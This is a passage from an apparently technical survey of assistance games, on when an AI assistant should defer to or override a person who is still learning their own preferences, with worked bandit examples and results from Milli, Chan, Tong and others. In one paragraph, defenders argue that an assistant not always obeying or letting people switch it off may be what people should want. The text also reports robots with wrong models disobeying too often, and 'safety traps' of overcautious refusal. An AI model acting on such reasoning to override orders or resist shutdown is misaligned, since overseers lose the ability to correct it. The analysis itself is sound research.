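Research on other kinds of deferral supports this. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that deferring in time is more valuable when early errors can't be undone. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses a robot designed to protect people's ability to reach their goals. The robot asks people to confirm a command because it expects them to make slips. If the command is irreversible, it has a further reason to wait, since obeying would end the person's chance to change their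 mind. It eventually obeys, because otherwise the person could never reach the goal of the command.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that a refusal lasts forever. A person who would reconsider next week loses only a week by refusing now, so the case for an uninvited trial is much weaker. Proposals that the assistant can repeat and the person can keep refusing need a separate model.

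### Obedience over many orders

Even without trials, an assistant that receives many instructions can learn what somebody wants better than any single instruction reveals. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot in this position. Each round offers new options, which differ in features the person cares about to different degrees. The person knows how much each feature matters to them, but chooses which option to order with some random error, so some orders are mistakes. The robot sees the order and can carry out that option or a different one. Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows the order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it expects to earn compared with following the order.

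They prove that the best possible robot never has a negative advantage in any round. This robot combines its prior beliefs with all the orders so far, including the current one, and picks the option with the highest expected reward. Obeying is always one of its options, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. They also prove that this robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational.

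This creates a trade-off between obedience and value. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person's orders, while one that learns from those orders eventually follows only the correct ones. When the person makes more mistakes, the robot can gain more from learning in the long run, but the gain takes longer to arrive because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

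All of this assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. If it only misjudges how error-prone they are, the damage may be small. Milli and colleagues consider a robot that acts on the preferences that make the person's orders so far most probable. It behaves the same way whatever error rate it assumes, because a different rate only rescales its estimate. The theoretically best robot is more sensitive to a wrong error rate, because the rate determines how much weight it gives the orders relative to its prior beliefs.

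In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cares about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

In one proposed test, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would choose the ordered option itself if it estimated the person's preferences from that order alone. If its choice often differs from the order, the person probably cares about something the robot's model omits, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, the test improved the results of robots whose models were missing features, and the other robots did as well as before.

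The model fails when a person is still learning what they want, and neither remedy addresses this. The pessimistic tea drinker from the drinks game orders tea for fifteen mornings because they have never tried coffee. If an assistant models them as noisily optimal with β = 1, each order multiplies the odds that they prefer tea by e, about 2.7. After fifteen orders, the assistant puts those odds at more than three million to one, when the true odds are even. The test doesn't detect the error, because a preference for tea would explain every order. Blind obedience doesn't help either, since an obedient assistant would also serve tea every morning.

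The theorem also doesn't account for the value of teaching the person. In its setting, unlike in the drinks game, what the robot does in one round doesn't affect what the person orders in the next.

### Whether the person's answer settles the matter

Critics of assistance games object that these models assume the person already knows what they want, so the assistant only has to extract it. Suppose an assistant asks someone what they want from a job. They answer "a high salary", and when it asks whether they are sure, they say yes. If the person knows their own reward function, the two answers are strong evidence, and the assistant should pursue salary above everything else. But a careful friend would ask about a job that pays twice as much and leaves no free evenings. The person may never have considered such a job, and their first answer described the jobs they knew.

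According to this objection, the assumption does little harm in ordinary use but becomes dangerous when a powerful system pushes it to extremes. In terms of the earlier calculation, the assistant has set q to 1 for every question, including questions about situations the person has never faced. Chan's version of the game, in which the person learns from experience, only partly addresses this. It keeps the reward fixed, but people may partly form their wants as they think about new cases.

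Defenders of assistance games address a different worry, that such an assistant won't always obey people or let them switch it off. They reply that this may be what a person should want, since good parents refuse some of a furious toddler's demands and still care about the child. They also aren't alarmed that the assistant would eventually settle on a fixed idea of what is good for the person, because with a long future ahead it would have good reason to spend a long time learning first. The calculation for T rounds follows the same logic, since information is worth more when there are more rounds in which to use it.

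As its proponents accept, the defence works only if the assistant has the right range of possible rewards and the right account of how behaviour reflects them, and nobody knows how to specify either. In the small-scale simulations of Milli and colleagues, the robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have, ignoring orders that could have corrected it. A learner makes the condition harder to satisfy, because their behaviour reflects both what they value and what they happen to have tried. The objection and the defence are therefore compatible. An assistant with a correct model should sometimes disobey, but someone who is still working out what they want is especially easy to model wrongly.

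One response is to treat an instruction to stop differently from other choices. The later paper by Benavoli and colleagues gives shutdown instructions absolute priority, so no gain on the task can justify evading one. The assistant may still use its own judgement about everything else. This protects people from an assistant with a bad model, but it can also stop an assistant with a good model from helping them. A pessimistic tea drinker could use the instruction to prevent every cup of coffee, and so never find out whether they prefer it.

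### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant and the assistant knows less. Real assistants often know things the person doesn't, so deferring can fail even if the person reasons perfectly.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) illustrates this with a person who wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code works on. Running modern code on the old version crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks for permission, asking reveals nothing about the code, so the person's best policy is to refuse if they have the old version and agree if they have the new one. Refusing prevents crashes, but it also blocks old code that would have worked. The assistant can do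 better by sometimes not asking, even though the person is fully rational and the two share the same goal.

An assistant that overrides people to protect them can be too cautious. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models a human who leads and an assistant that may refuse an instruction in order to prevent harm. It identifies "safety traps", in which the pair avoids harm indefinitely but never reaches the human's goal.

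Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, examines what a request for permission can communicate. Tong's game builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI agent decides when to ask and a human decides when to step in. In Tong's version, only the human knows what she values, and only the AI knows how good its proposed action is.

His example is a warehouse robot that plans to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The floor operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. A safe grasp is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects a payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and lets the robot proceed. She would intervene only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. Asking her carries a penalty of 100. If she treats the request as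 routine, her estimate stays at 30% and she still approves. The robot therefore gains nothing by asking, so it proceeds without doing so, and the rack collapses.

The two could avoid this if both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator would then learn of the hazard from the request, and she would stop the grasp whatever she had believed before. The robot isn't sure how much she would mind a collapse, but asking is worthwhile as long as the chance that she would want to prevent one exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. If the chance is 50%, the arrangement is worth 96 per decision on average. An assistant that asks about everything loses this benefit, because the person can no longer tell from a request whether there is danger.

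Tong also considers repeated rounds, in which the operator can learn from accidents. The robot can also ask early, even though she will approve this time, so that she takes the hazard seriously from the next round on. Tong shows that such early requests can be better than never asking, but leaves open whether they are better than learning from accidents. In the warehouse they aren't, because she learns enough from the first hazardous grasp. Even the mildest outcome, an apparently normal pick, is twice as likely after a hazardous grasp as after a safe one. By Bayes' rule, seeing one raises her estimate from 30% to 46%, which is above her threshold. The early request loses 100 with no benefit, so asking helps in this example only if she acts on the request in the same round.

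Unlike a learner, the operator knows how bad a collapsed rack would be for her. She lacks only a fact about the bracket, which the robot can convey by asking. A person who has never tasted coffee lacks a fact about their own reward. The assistant doesn't have this fact either, so it can't convey it through a request or warning, and someone has to make coffee for the person to taste.

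## Inferring preferences from someone who is still learning

To override a learner well, an assistant needs to estimate how good each option is for them. It sees the learner's choices but never the resulting rewards, so it has to infer the rewards from the choices. Chan and colleagues call this task the inverse bandit. A learner plays an ordinary bandit problem and follows a strategy, a rule that gives the probability of each pick based on past picks and their rewards. An observer sees only the picks, h₁ to hₜ, and must recover θ, the parameters of the options' reward distributions. The observer doesn't intervene, so the learner always gets what they picked.

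Inferring someone's preferences is fairly easy when they already know their tastes. Their picks are independent draws with fixed probabilities, and in the long run the option they pick most often is the best one. A learner's picks depend on one another, because each result can change what the learner tries next.

### Three readings of the same choices

As a new example, suppose an observer sees someone use desk layout A for three days and then layout B for two. Each layout gives a good day with some unknown probability, and the observer initially treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. What the observer can infer from these choices depends on who made them.

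- The person may know which layout is better and pick it 80% of the time. The sequence contains one more A than B, so the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or four to one, that A is better. The order of the picks makes no difference.
- The person may be a learner who keeps a layout after a good day and switches after a bad one. They stayed with A twice, so its first two days were good. They then left, so the third was bad. They stayed with B after the fourth day, so that was good too. The fifth result won't show until the next pick. A has therefore succeeded two times out of three and B once out of once, and by Bayes' rule B is the better layout with probability 60%.
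- The person may have decided in advance to give A three days and B two. The picks then contain no information about either layout, and the odds stay even.

### Five choices among four options

Chan and colleagues measured how an observer's beliefs are affected when it assumes the wrong strategy for a learner. They simulated learners who chose five times among four options, each of which gave a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise. For each learner, they computed the observer's beliefs about the four probabilities twice, once using the learner's true strategy and once assuming that the learner was noisily optimal. They scored each set of beliefs by the logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the true values.

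| Learner | How they choose | Score with the true strategy | Score if the observer assumes they know their tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | The option with the best record 90% of the time, otherwise a random one | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | The same option after a success, a random other one after a failure | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | Each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far | 0.02 | −0.23 |
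| Upper credible limit | Usually the option with the highest optimistic estimate, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | The best possible rule when later rewards count for less | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Noisily optimal | The truly best option 90% of the time, otherwise a random one | n/a | 1.55 |

Before the first pick, the observer considers every combination of the four probabilities equally likely. This gives a density of 1 everywhere, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score starts at 0. A positive score means the picks moved the observer's beliefs towards the truth. A negative score means the picks moved those beliefs away from the truth, and the observer would have had a better estimate by ignoring them.

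Three learners produced negative scores: ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and upper credible limit. Chan and colleagues mention only the first two in their discussion, but upper credible limit has the lowest score in their table. It is also the rule in the set that researchers have used to model how people play bandits.

The cause is the observer's overconfidence. A noisily optimal person with these settings picks the best option 92.5% of the time, counting lucky random picks. After seeing a single pick, an observer who assumes the person behaves this way is 92.5% sure that the pick is the best of the four options. But a learner with no experience picks at random in the first round, so the actual chance is 25%. Win-stay-lose-shift and Gittins index learners may have done less damage because both tend to stay with an option that has just rewarded them, so their repeated picks favour good options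 even when the observer wrongly assumes they are noisily optimal.

The numbers are rough. If an observer learns only which of four equally likely options is best, the density at the truth can rise at most fourfold. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, but the last row has 1.55, so either the densities are approximate or the logarithm has another base. Scores as close to zero as 0.02 and 0.03 are weak evidence, but they do suggest that five picks from some learners reveal almost nothing, even to an observer with the right model.

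### Estimating rewards from when the learner gives up

A longer sequence of choices can reveal much more. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) estimates the average reward of every option from a single learner's choices. Someone who always picks the best option gives no clue to how bad the others are. A learner tries the others for a while, and when they stop depends on how bad those options turned out to be.

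The simplest case is a learner who eliminates options. They try each remaining option in turn and track its average result, along with a margin of error C that shrinks with more trials. They drop an option once its average falls 2C below the best one. The observer can't see the averages, but it can count the trials, and C depends only on that count and the length of the game. The gap between the dropped option and the best one must therefore be about 2C at the dropped option's last trial.

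A learner takes longer to reject an option that is closer to the best, so an observer can estimate how much worse an option is from when the learner drops it. For a game of T rounds, the usual margin after n trials is C = √(2 ln T / n). If a learner with two desk layouts and 1,000 days drops layout B after 153 trials, C is about 0.30, and the observer estimates that B is worse by twice that, or 0.60. If the learner drops B after 345 trials, the estimate is 0.40.

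A similar method works for learners who follow an upper confidence bound rule. When such a learner last switches from an inferior option to the best one, the two options have nearly the same average reward plus bonus. The difference between their average rewards is therefore close to the difference between their bonuses, which the observer can again compute from the trial counts.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. Let E[nᵢ] be the expected number of times the learner tries inferior option i. For every problem with rewards of 0 or 1 and success rates between a quarter and three quarters, there is a second problem such that, on at least one of the two, the expected error for option i is at least

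(1/16) · min(1/√E[nᵢ], 1).

Even someone who saw all the rewards could estimate an average reward from n trials only to within about 1/√n. The two estimation procedures come within a logarithmic factor of this limit.

A learner who quickly stops trying bad options reveals less about them. In T rounds, a competent learner tries an inferior option only about ln T/Δ² times, where Δ is the gap in value between that option and the best one. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles ln T, which reduces an observer's error in estimating the inferior option by only about 30%. In simulations with two options, the observer's average squared error was roughly inversely proportional to the learner's regret. In simulations with four, the observer's estimates were worst for the options furthest from the best.

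When a learner picks an option only a few times before rejecting it, the assistant has little evidence of its value. This may not matter if the learner was right to reject the option, since an assistant rarely needs to know exactly how bad it is. It matters more if the learner dropped the option after an unlucky start, because the assistant might do well to bring it back but has little basis for judging whether to do so.

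The method also depends on knowing the learner's rule. Some learners with low regret pick at random for a fixed period and then commit to whichever option did best. Because the length of that period doesn't depend on the rewards, their picks show which option won but not the size of any gap. Guo and colleagues also considered an estimate that uses only the number of picks and no details of the rule, and found that its error doesn't shrink to zero however long the game lasts. An observer that knows the type of rule but not its constants can still work out the relative sizes of the gaps, for example that one option falls twice as far short of the best as another.

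One of Guo and colleagues' tests used data on battery charging, where the "learner" is a program that searches for the charging method that makes a battery last longest. An engineer may well know the rule such a program follows, but nobody knows the rule a particular person follows. Guo and colleagues list as an open problem the case of learners who, like people, choose partly at random.

### When only part of the rule is known

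Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer if it assumes only that the learner's average regret falls to zero. In general, it can identify the best option and nothing more. A film viewer who has settled on thrillers may dislike every other genre, or may enjoy every genre equally and have no reason to switch. Both viewers have zero regret and make identical choices, so any estimate of the full rewards must stay wrong for at least one of them. An assistant therefore can't tell from these choices whether the viewer would enjoy another genre when no thriller is available.

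The second learner follows Boltzmann choice, picking each option with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward), where β measures how closely choices follow estimates. As the learner's estimates approach the true rewards, the observer can infer those rewards from how often the learner picks each option. Suppose β is 1 and a viewer watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. Thrillers are then better than comedies by ln(60/30), or 0.69, and comedies are better than documentaries by ln(30/10), or 1.10. If the learner's total estimation error over T rounds grows like √T, the observer's average error per round shrinks roughly like √(ln T/T).

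This viewer reveals more because they keep watching documentaries, however sure they are that they prefer thrillers. In a bandit problem, their regret would keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. If they spend that 10% of their viewing on documentaries for variety, the formula wrongly counts their liking for variety as a small reward.

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to tasks in which one action affects the next. In its example, Bob can't understand the rules of a Japanese board game but watches Alice practise until she beats her grandfather. Bob wants to work out what counts as winning and then play better than Alice.

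They describe the learner by a series of policies, each of which gives the probability of every action a in every state s. The learner improves from policy π₁ to π₂ by a "soft" step, which favours actions that did well under π₁ but keeps some randomness:

π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α).

Here Q is the long-run value of an action if the learner goes back to π₁ afterwards, and α sets the amount of randomness. Taking logarithms gives Q, up to a constant for each state. The observer then subtracts the value of everything that happens later, which leaves an immediate reward of

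r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ · E[KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′))],

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much the policy changed there. Two successive policies are enough. The result may differ from the true reward function, but only in ways that leave the best policy the same. In a bandit problem there is only one state, so the second term is the same for all options and the formula reduces to the logarithms used for the film viewer.

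In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer two exact policies. The learner's score had risen from −19.7 to 0.72, and the observer, trained on the reward it recovered, scored 5.68, the highest possible. They then gave it only samples of behaviour from learners that mostly didn't follow the assumed rule. The observer still beat three of the four learners, but scored 3.65 against 3.99 for the fourth, a Q-learner.

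Jacq and colleagues also tested simulated robots, scoring the observer on a scale where 0 is the performance of the learner's first observed policy and 1 that of its last. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three robots, but −0.99 on the fourth, a one-legged hopper, which is much worse than the learner's first policy. They suggest that the hopper fell over so often early in training that the observer mistook lying on the ground for a goal. If so, the observer made the same mistake as an assistant that reads a learner's early errors as preferences.

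The robots held each policy fixed while the observer collected 2,048 pairs of states and actions. A person may change their behaviour after every choice, which makes each policy much harder to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) keeps the same two roles but replaces the soft step with the assumption that the learner adjusts its policy along a gradient, the direction of steepest improvement.

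### Recovering what the learner currently believes

In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover the learner's beliefs instead of the true rewards. Their observer doesn't know the exact learning rule, but assumes that the learner chooses partly at random and behaves much like a reference family of strategies, which includes close approximations to Thompson sampling.

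In this family the learner has an estimate μₐ of each option's reward and an uncertainty σₐ about it. They pick option a with probability

qₐ = v((μₐ − κ)/σₐ),

where v is a known increasing function and κ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer applies the inverse of v to each probability, which gives zₐ = (μₐ − κ)/σₐ, and so μₐ = zₐσₐ + κ. It doesn't know κ and can recover the beliefs only up to this constant. The constant cancels when the observer compares two options, so the believed gap between the most-picked option b and option a is z_bσ_b − zₐσₐ.

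The observer can calculate the uncertainties without knowing the rewards. If the learner's beliefs and the rewards are normally distributed, σₐ depends only on the starting uncertainty, the noise in the rewards and which options the learner has tried. The recovery is exact if the observer knows these quantities, the function v and the probability of each pick.

In practice the observer has to estimate the choice probabilities, and small errors can matter a great deal when the learner has nearly settled on one option, because very different beliefs then produce almost the same behaviour. Suppose v is the cumulative normal distribution, and the learner has tried layout A nine times and B three times, with starting uncertainty and noise both equal to 1. If they now pick B 20% of the time, they believe A is better by about 0.69. If the true figure is 20.9%, the believed gap changes by less than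 0.03. But the gap is 1.90 if they pick B 1% of the time and 2.52 if they pick it 0.1% of the time, so the same error of 0.9 percentage points changes the estimate by 0.62.

The guarantees therefore cover only rounds in which the learner picks something other than their usual favourite and both options have at least some minimum probability. Petriconi and colleagues prove that the average error is proportional to the error in the estimated probabilities and shrinks as the game gets longer. If the learner only approximately follows the reference strategy, the bound grows with the mismatches in choice probabilities and beliefs.

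This result averages the error over all rounds, though, and counts rounds outside the covered set as zero error. The average therefore falls partly because a settled learner produces fewer covered rounds. In simulations with three other random strategies, the error within the covered rounds levelled off while the overall average kept falling. Those simulations used the exact pick probabilities and covered only rounds in which both options had at least a 40% chance of being picked.

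An observer could estimate the probabilities from pick frequencies if the learner made many choices before updating their beliefs. With four options and 20 batches of 1,000 picks, every frequency would be within about 6 percentage points of the true probability, with 95% confidence. People don't make a thousand choices without learning from any of them, so this method suits automated learners better.

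A person's beliefs are still useful to an assistant, especially if it also knows how many times they have tried each option. A low estimate is probably right after fifty tries but may be worth testing after one. However, the method doesn't work for the pessimistic tea drinker, because they never choose at random between drinks once they have tasted one.

### Separating preferences from errors

All of these methods assume some link between what people value and what they pick. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer cannot infer preferences without such an assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which contains all the person's reasoning and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour that the planner produces from the reward function.

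Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. For example, fifteen mornings of tea are consistent with someone who likes tea and picks what they like, but equally consistent with someone who hates tea and always picks what they like least, or someone who doesn't care and drinks tea out of habit.

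Collecting more of a person's choices doesn't help an observer infer their preferences, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Watching the person learn doesn't help either, because their whole history can count as part of the situation, which makes the learning process another fixed pattern of behaviour.

Choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, does not identify a person's preferences either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A planner that ignores the reward function takes hardly more code than the behaviour itself, so it is among the simplest explanations. Adding one short instruction to a sensible explanation can also reverse both the reward function and the planner's aim.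 The resulting explanation predicts the same choices and is about as simple, but gives the person exactly opposite preferences. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language.

They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The methods for inferring a learner's preferences rely on the following assumptions.

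| Method | Assumed link between rewards and picks | What else the observer must know | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | One specified learning strategy | How likely each set of rewards is at the start | Probabilities for the possible rewards |
| Guo and colleagues | A specified elimination or upper confidence bound rule | The rule's constants and the best option's average reward | The average reward of every option |
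| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, low regret | Average regret falls to zero | Nothing further | The best option |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Boltzmann choice | Better-looking options are more likely, and estimates approach the truth | β | All rewards, up to a constant |
| Jacq and colleagues | Each policy is a soft improvement on the last | Two successive policies, how actions change the state, α and γ | A reward function with the same best policy |
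| Petriconi and colleagues | Picks roughly follow a known function of estimates and uncertainty | Pick probabilities, starting uncertainty and noise | The gaps the learner currently believes in |

All of these studies tested their methods with computer programs as the learners. The assumptions are reasonable starting points, but none of these tests shows that they hold for people.

Even a correct assumption may leave the rewards unknown. An observer who knew that the tea drinker was a pessimist would learn nothing about coffee from fifteen cups of tea, but it would know that the tea orders weren't evidence against coffee. The observers in these studies only watch, so they can't serve a coffee to find out more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open how much an observer could learn by acting.

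## Conditions under which overriding helps or harms

Overriding a learner changes what they experience, and so what they ask for next. Chan and colleagues prove four propositions about when this turns out well, all for the interception form, in which the assistant sees the learner's pick in every round. The proofs include no worked numbers, so the figures for desk layouts in this section are new calculations. As before, layout A gives a good day 70% of the time and layout B 50%, so each day at B yields 0.2 fewer good days on average than a day at A.

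### A person who knows what they like

Proposition 1 is about a noisily optimal person. They pick each option i with a fixed probability fᵢ, independently of earlier rounds, and they pick the best option more often than any other. They needn't pick it more than half the time. With four options, 28% is enough if each of the others gets 24%. The assistant simply carries out whichever option the person has picked most often so far. The expected regret, added up over any number of rounds, is then at most

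Σᵢ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²,

where f* is the probability of picking the best option and the sum runs over the inferior ones.

Suppose someone picks layout A 70% of the time and B 30%. The square roots are about 0.837 and 0.548, and the square of their difference is 0.0835. The bound is 0.2/0.0835, or about 2.4. The person's expected total loss can't exceed this, however long they keep the desk.

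Chan and colleagues prove this by noting that the assistant makes a mistake in round t only if an inferior option has at least as many picks as the best one. A Chernoff bound, which limits the chance that an average of independent draws falls far from its mean, shows that this probability is at most exp(−t(√f* − √fᵢ)²). This limit shrinks by a constant factor each round, so the probabilities have a finite sum. For the desk, the sum allows at most 12 days at the wrong layout, which gives 12 × 0.2 = 2.4.

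The true loss is smaller still. With two options and ties broken at random, the expected number of wrong days is exactly 2f₁f₂/(f₁ − f₂)². For a 70/30 split, that is about 2.6 days, or a total regret of 0.53. An assistant that copied every pick would add 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of regret a day. Its total would pass 0.53 on the ninth day and keep growing.

A bandit player can't achieve finite regret on every problem, because they have to use rounds on inferior options to identify them. The noisily optimal person already knows which options are inferior. Under interception, each of their picks reveals a little of this information, even if the assistant carries out a different option. In the preemptive form, the assistant would see a pick only by letting it stand, and each pick it let stand would lose 0.06 on average. The assistant would then face the same trade-off as the bandit player, and its total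 regret could no longer stay finite.

The bound also depends heavily on how clearly the person favours the best option. If they pick A 51% of the time and B 49%, the bound rises to 1,000 and the exact figure to 250. The result reverses if the person has a systematic bias. Someone who picks B 60% of the time out of habit loses 0.12 a day when the assistant copies them, but 0.2 a day under the majority rule, which eventually gives them B every day.

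### The same rule with a learner

Proposition 3 keeps the majority rule but drops the requirement that picks be independent. If the person's strategy picks the best option most often, the person and assistant together are consistent, meaning that their average regret per round falls to zero. This is because the best option eventually becomes the person's most frequent pick and remains so, after which the assistant makes no more mistakes.

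The condition has to hold while the assistant is interfering, and the interference can make it fail. It may therefore not cover most learners, even though many of them end up favouring the best option once they have enough experience.

An ε-greedy learner picks at random 10% of the time, so with two layouts they ask for the one they currently think is better 95% of the time. If the assistant never overrides them, they keep trying both layouts forever and eventually learn that A is better. After that, they lose only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 a day from random picks of B.

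Now suppose the assistant applies the majority rule. The learner tries each layout once, and with probability 0.15, A gives a bad day and B a good one. The learner then asks for B on 95% of days. Once B leads, the assistant treats each request for A as a slip and carries out B instead, which removes the learner's only way of finding out more about A. There is a 90% chance that B takes the lead on the next pick and never loses it, and the learner then loses 0.2 a day forever. Averaged over good and bad starts, the long-run loss is at least 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.027 a day, nearly three times what the learner would lose alone.

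### How a greedy learner gets locked in

Chan and colleagues prove in Proposition 4 that the majority rule can fail with a greedy learner, who never picks at random. In their example, the learner knows the average reward of one option but not the other. Suppose layout B is the learner's old one, worth exactly 0.5 every day, and layout A is new. The learner will ask for A as long as its average is at least 0.5, starting on the first day. If the requests are tied, the assistant follows the latest one. The pair can then get stuck.

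1. The learner asks for A on day 1 and the assistant sets it up. The day goes badly, which has probability 0.3, so A's average is 0.
2. On day 2 the learner asks for B. Each layout now has one request, so the assistant sets up B, which pays 0.5 as expected.
3. On day 3 the learner knows nothing more about A than before, so they ask for B again. B now has the majority.
4. Every later day is like day 3. B's lead grows by one request a day, and the learner never gets another day at A.

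The general proof has the same two parts. Once the learner and the assistant both choose the known option in the same round, they choose it in every later round. This happens with positive probability, so the average regret can't fall to zero. In the example, the average regret is at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 a day.

Even without an assistant, the greedy learner often gets stuck, because they give up on A the first time its average drops below 0.5, which happens with probability 3/7, or 43%. The majority rule lowers that to about one in three. If the learner has asked for A many times before a run of bad days, A keeps its majority for a while after they start asking for B, and the extra days at A can raise its average again. The rule therefore helps this learner slightly against late bad luck, but not against a bad first day. It did more harm to the ε-greedy learner because it prevented exploration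 they would otherwise have done.

Proposition 4 establishes only that at least one such problem exists, but other work suggests that failure is the usual case. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when a greedy player who sees the rewards gets stuck, if the player considers a finite list of reward functions possible. It depends on whether knowing the true average reward of an inferior option is enough to prove that the option is inferior.

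In the drinks game it is, for anyone who uses the fact that the two values add up to 1. But knowing that B gives a good day half the time doesn't reveal whether A is better or worse. A world in which A succeeds 30% of the time looks just like the real one to somebody who only uses B. Slivkins and colleagues call such a world a decoy. They prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy player who has tried each option once gets permanently stuck with positive probability, though that probability may be very small.

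The majority rule doesn't help in these cases. If the learner has asked for each option once and then asks only for B, B has the majority from the next request onwards, so the assistant does exactly what the learner would have chosen alone.

More initial experience gives less protection than one might expect. For two options with rewards of 0 or 1, *Bandit Social Learning* proves a lower bound on the failure probability that is proportional to the gap between the options and doesn't fall exponentially as the number of initial samples grows. A few optimists among the choosers help a great deal because they return to options that others abandoned too early.

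Planning a little way ahead isn't enough for learners either. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* studies choosers who each make a fixed number of decisions in a row and may experiment early to do better later. Even though every chooser sees all past results, the group still has a positive probability of settling on the worse option, however large that number is, provided each try carries some small penalty. The same mathematics describes a single person who plans only within each burst of activity. A learner who experiments sensibly within each week can therefore still need somebody else to make them try an abandoned option again.

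### Copying every pick

An assistant can always avoid harm by carrying out every pick unchanged, because the learner then has the same experiences they would have had alone. If the learner's regret grows logarithmically when they choose alone, the pair's regret does too. This holds however the learner chooses, so this rule is a natural baseline for every other rule.

This guarantee is only relative, because an assistant that copies a stuck learner leaves them stuck. The learner in the last example would still have a 43% chance of never going back to A.

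The guarantee also holds only if the assistant always copies. After a single override, the learner has had a different experience and may make different picks later. If an assistant overrides for a month and then copies, the person is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as they would have alone. They may have learned something useful in that month, or picked up a misleading first impression of an option they would have left for later.

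### Scheduled trials

Proposition 2 gives a rule that prevents the lock-in. It applies to a noisily greedy learner, who makes mistakes but picks the option with the best average to date more often than any other option. The assistant reserves some rounds for each option in advance. Every option must get infinitely many reserved rounds, but the share of all rounds that are reserved must fall to zero. In a reserved round, the assistant carries out the scheduled option whatever the learner picks. In every other round, it carries out the learner's most frequent pick so far.

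In the proof, every option gets unlimited trials, so the learner's averages approach the true ones by the law of large numbers. From some round on, the option that looks best to the learner is the best one, and they pick it most often. Eventually the learner has picked it more times in total than any other option. After that, the assistant makes mistakes only in reserved rounds, which become increasingly rare.

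The rule's scheduled trials make up for the greedy learner's lack of exploration. Following the majority filters out random slips, which make an ε-greedy learner lose 0.01 a day even after they know which layout is better. The assistant needs both parts of the rule, because if it ran the trials but otherwise copied every pick, it would let the slips through forever, and if it only followed the majority, it would suppress the learner's own experiments.

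Suppose the assistant reserves every day whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9 and so on) for trials, alternating between the layouts. Trials take up 10 of the first 100 days and 100 of the first 10,000, so their share falls from 10% to 1%. Half the trials are of B, and the total regret from those is 1 after 100 days and 10 after 10,000.

The rule also works for a noisily optimal person, since their picks favour the best option whatever happens on trial days. An assistant can therefore use it even when it can't tell whether someone knows their own tastes. Trials are wasted on a person who does, and raise their regret over 10,000 days from about 0.5 to more than 10, but that is far less than the 2,000 that a learner stuck at B would lose.

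*Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems* (Qi, Guo and Zhu, 2023) analyses several schedules for forcing a single player, who sees the rewards, to try neglected options. The player takes the best-looking option unless another has gone untried for too long, in which case they must try that one again. If the permitted gap between tries has a fixed upper limit, the number of wasted rounds is proportional to T, the total number of rounds. If the gap grows by one round after each full cycle, the player tries an inferior option a number of times proportional to √T. If the gap grows exponentially but slowly, that number is proportional to (ln T)².

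The gaps can also grow so fast that the player takes too long to correct a wrong estimate. In the analysis by Qi and colleagues, exponential gaps guarantee a logarithmic number of wasted rounds only if they grow slowly enough for the problem. For the two layouts, the limit is about 2% a cycle. The player can't calculate this limit at the start because it depends on the difference in average reward between the options and the spread of their rewards. An assistant that never sees a reward is even less able to calculate it.

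### What a guarantee in the limit leaves out

Consistency only describes what happens eventually. A pair that used the worst layout for a million days and made no mistakes afterwards would still be consistent. Proposition 2 gives no rate, so it doesn't guarantee that a learner will be better off after a month or even a decade.

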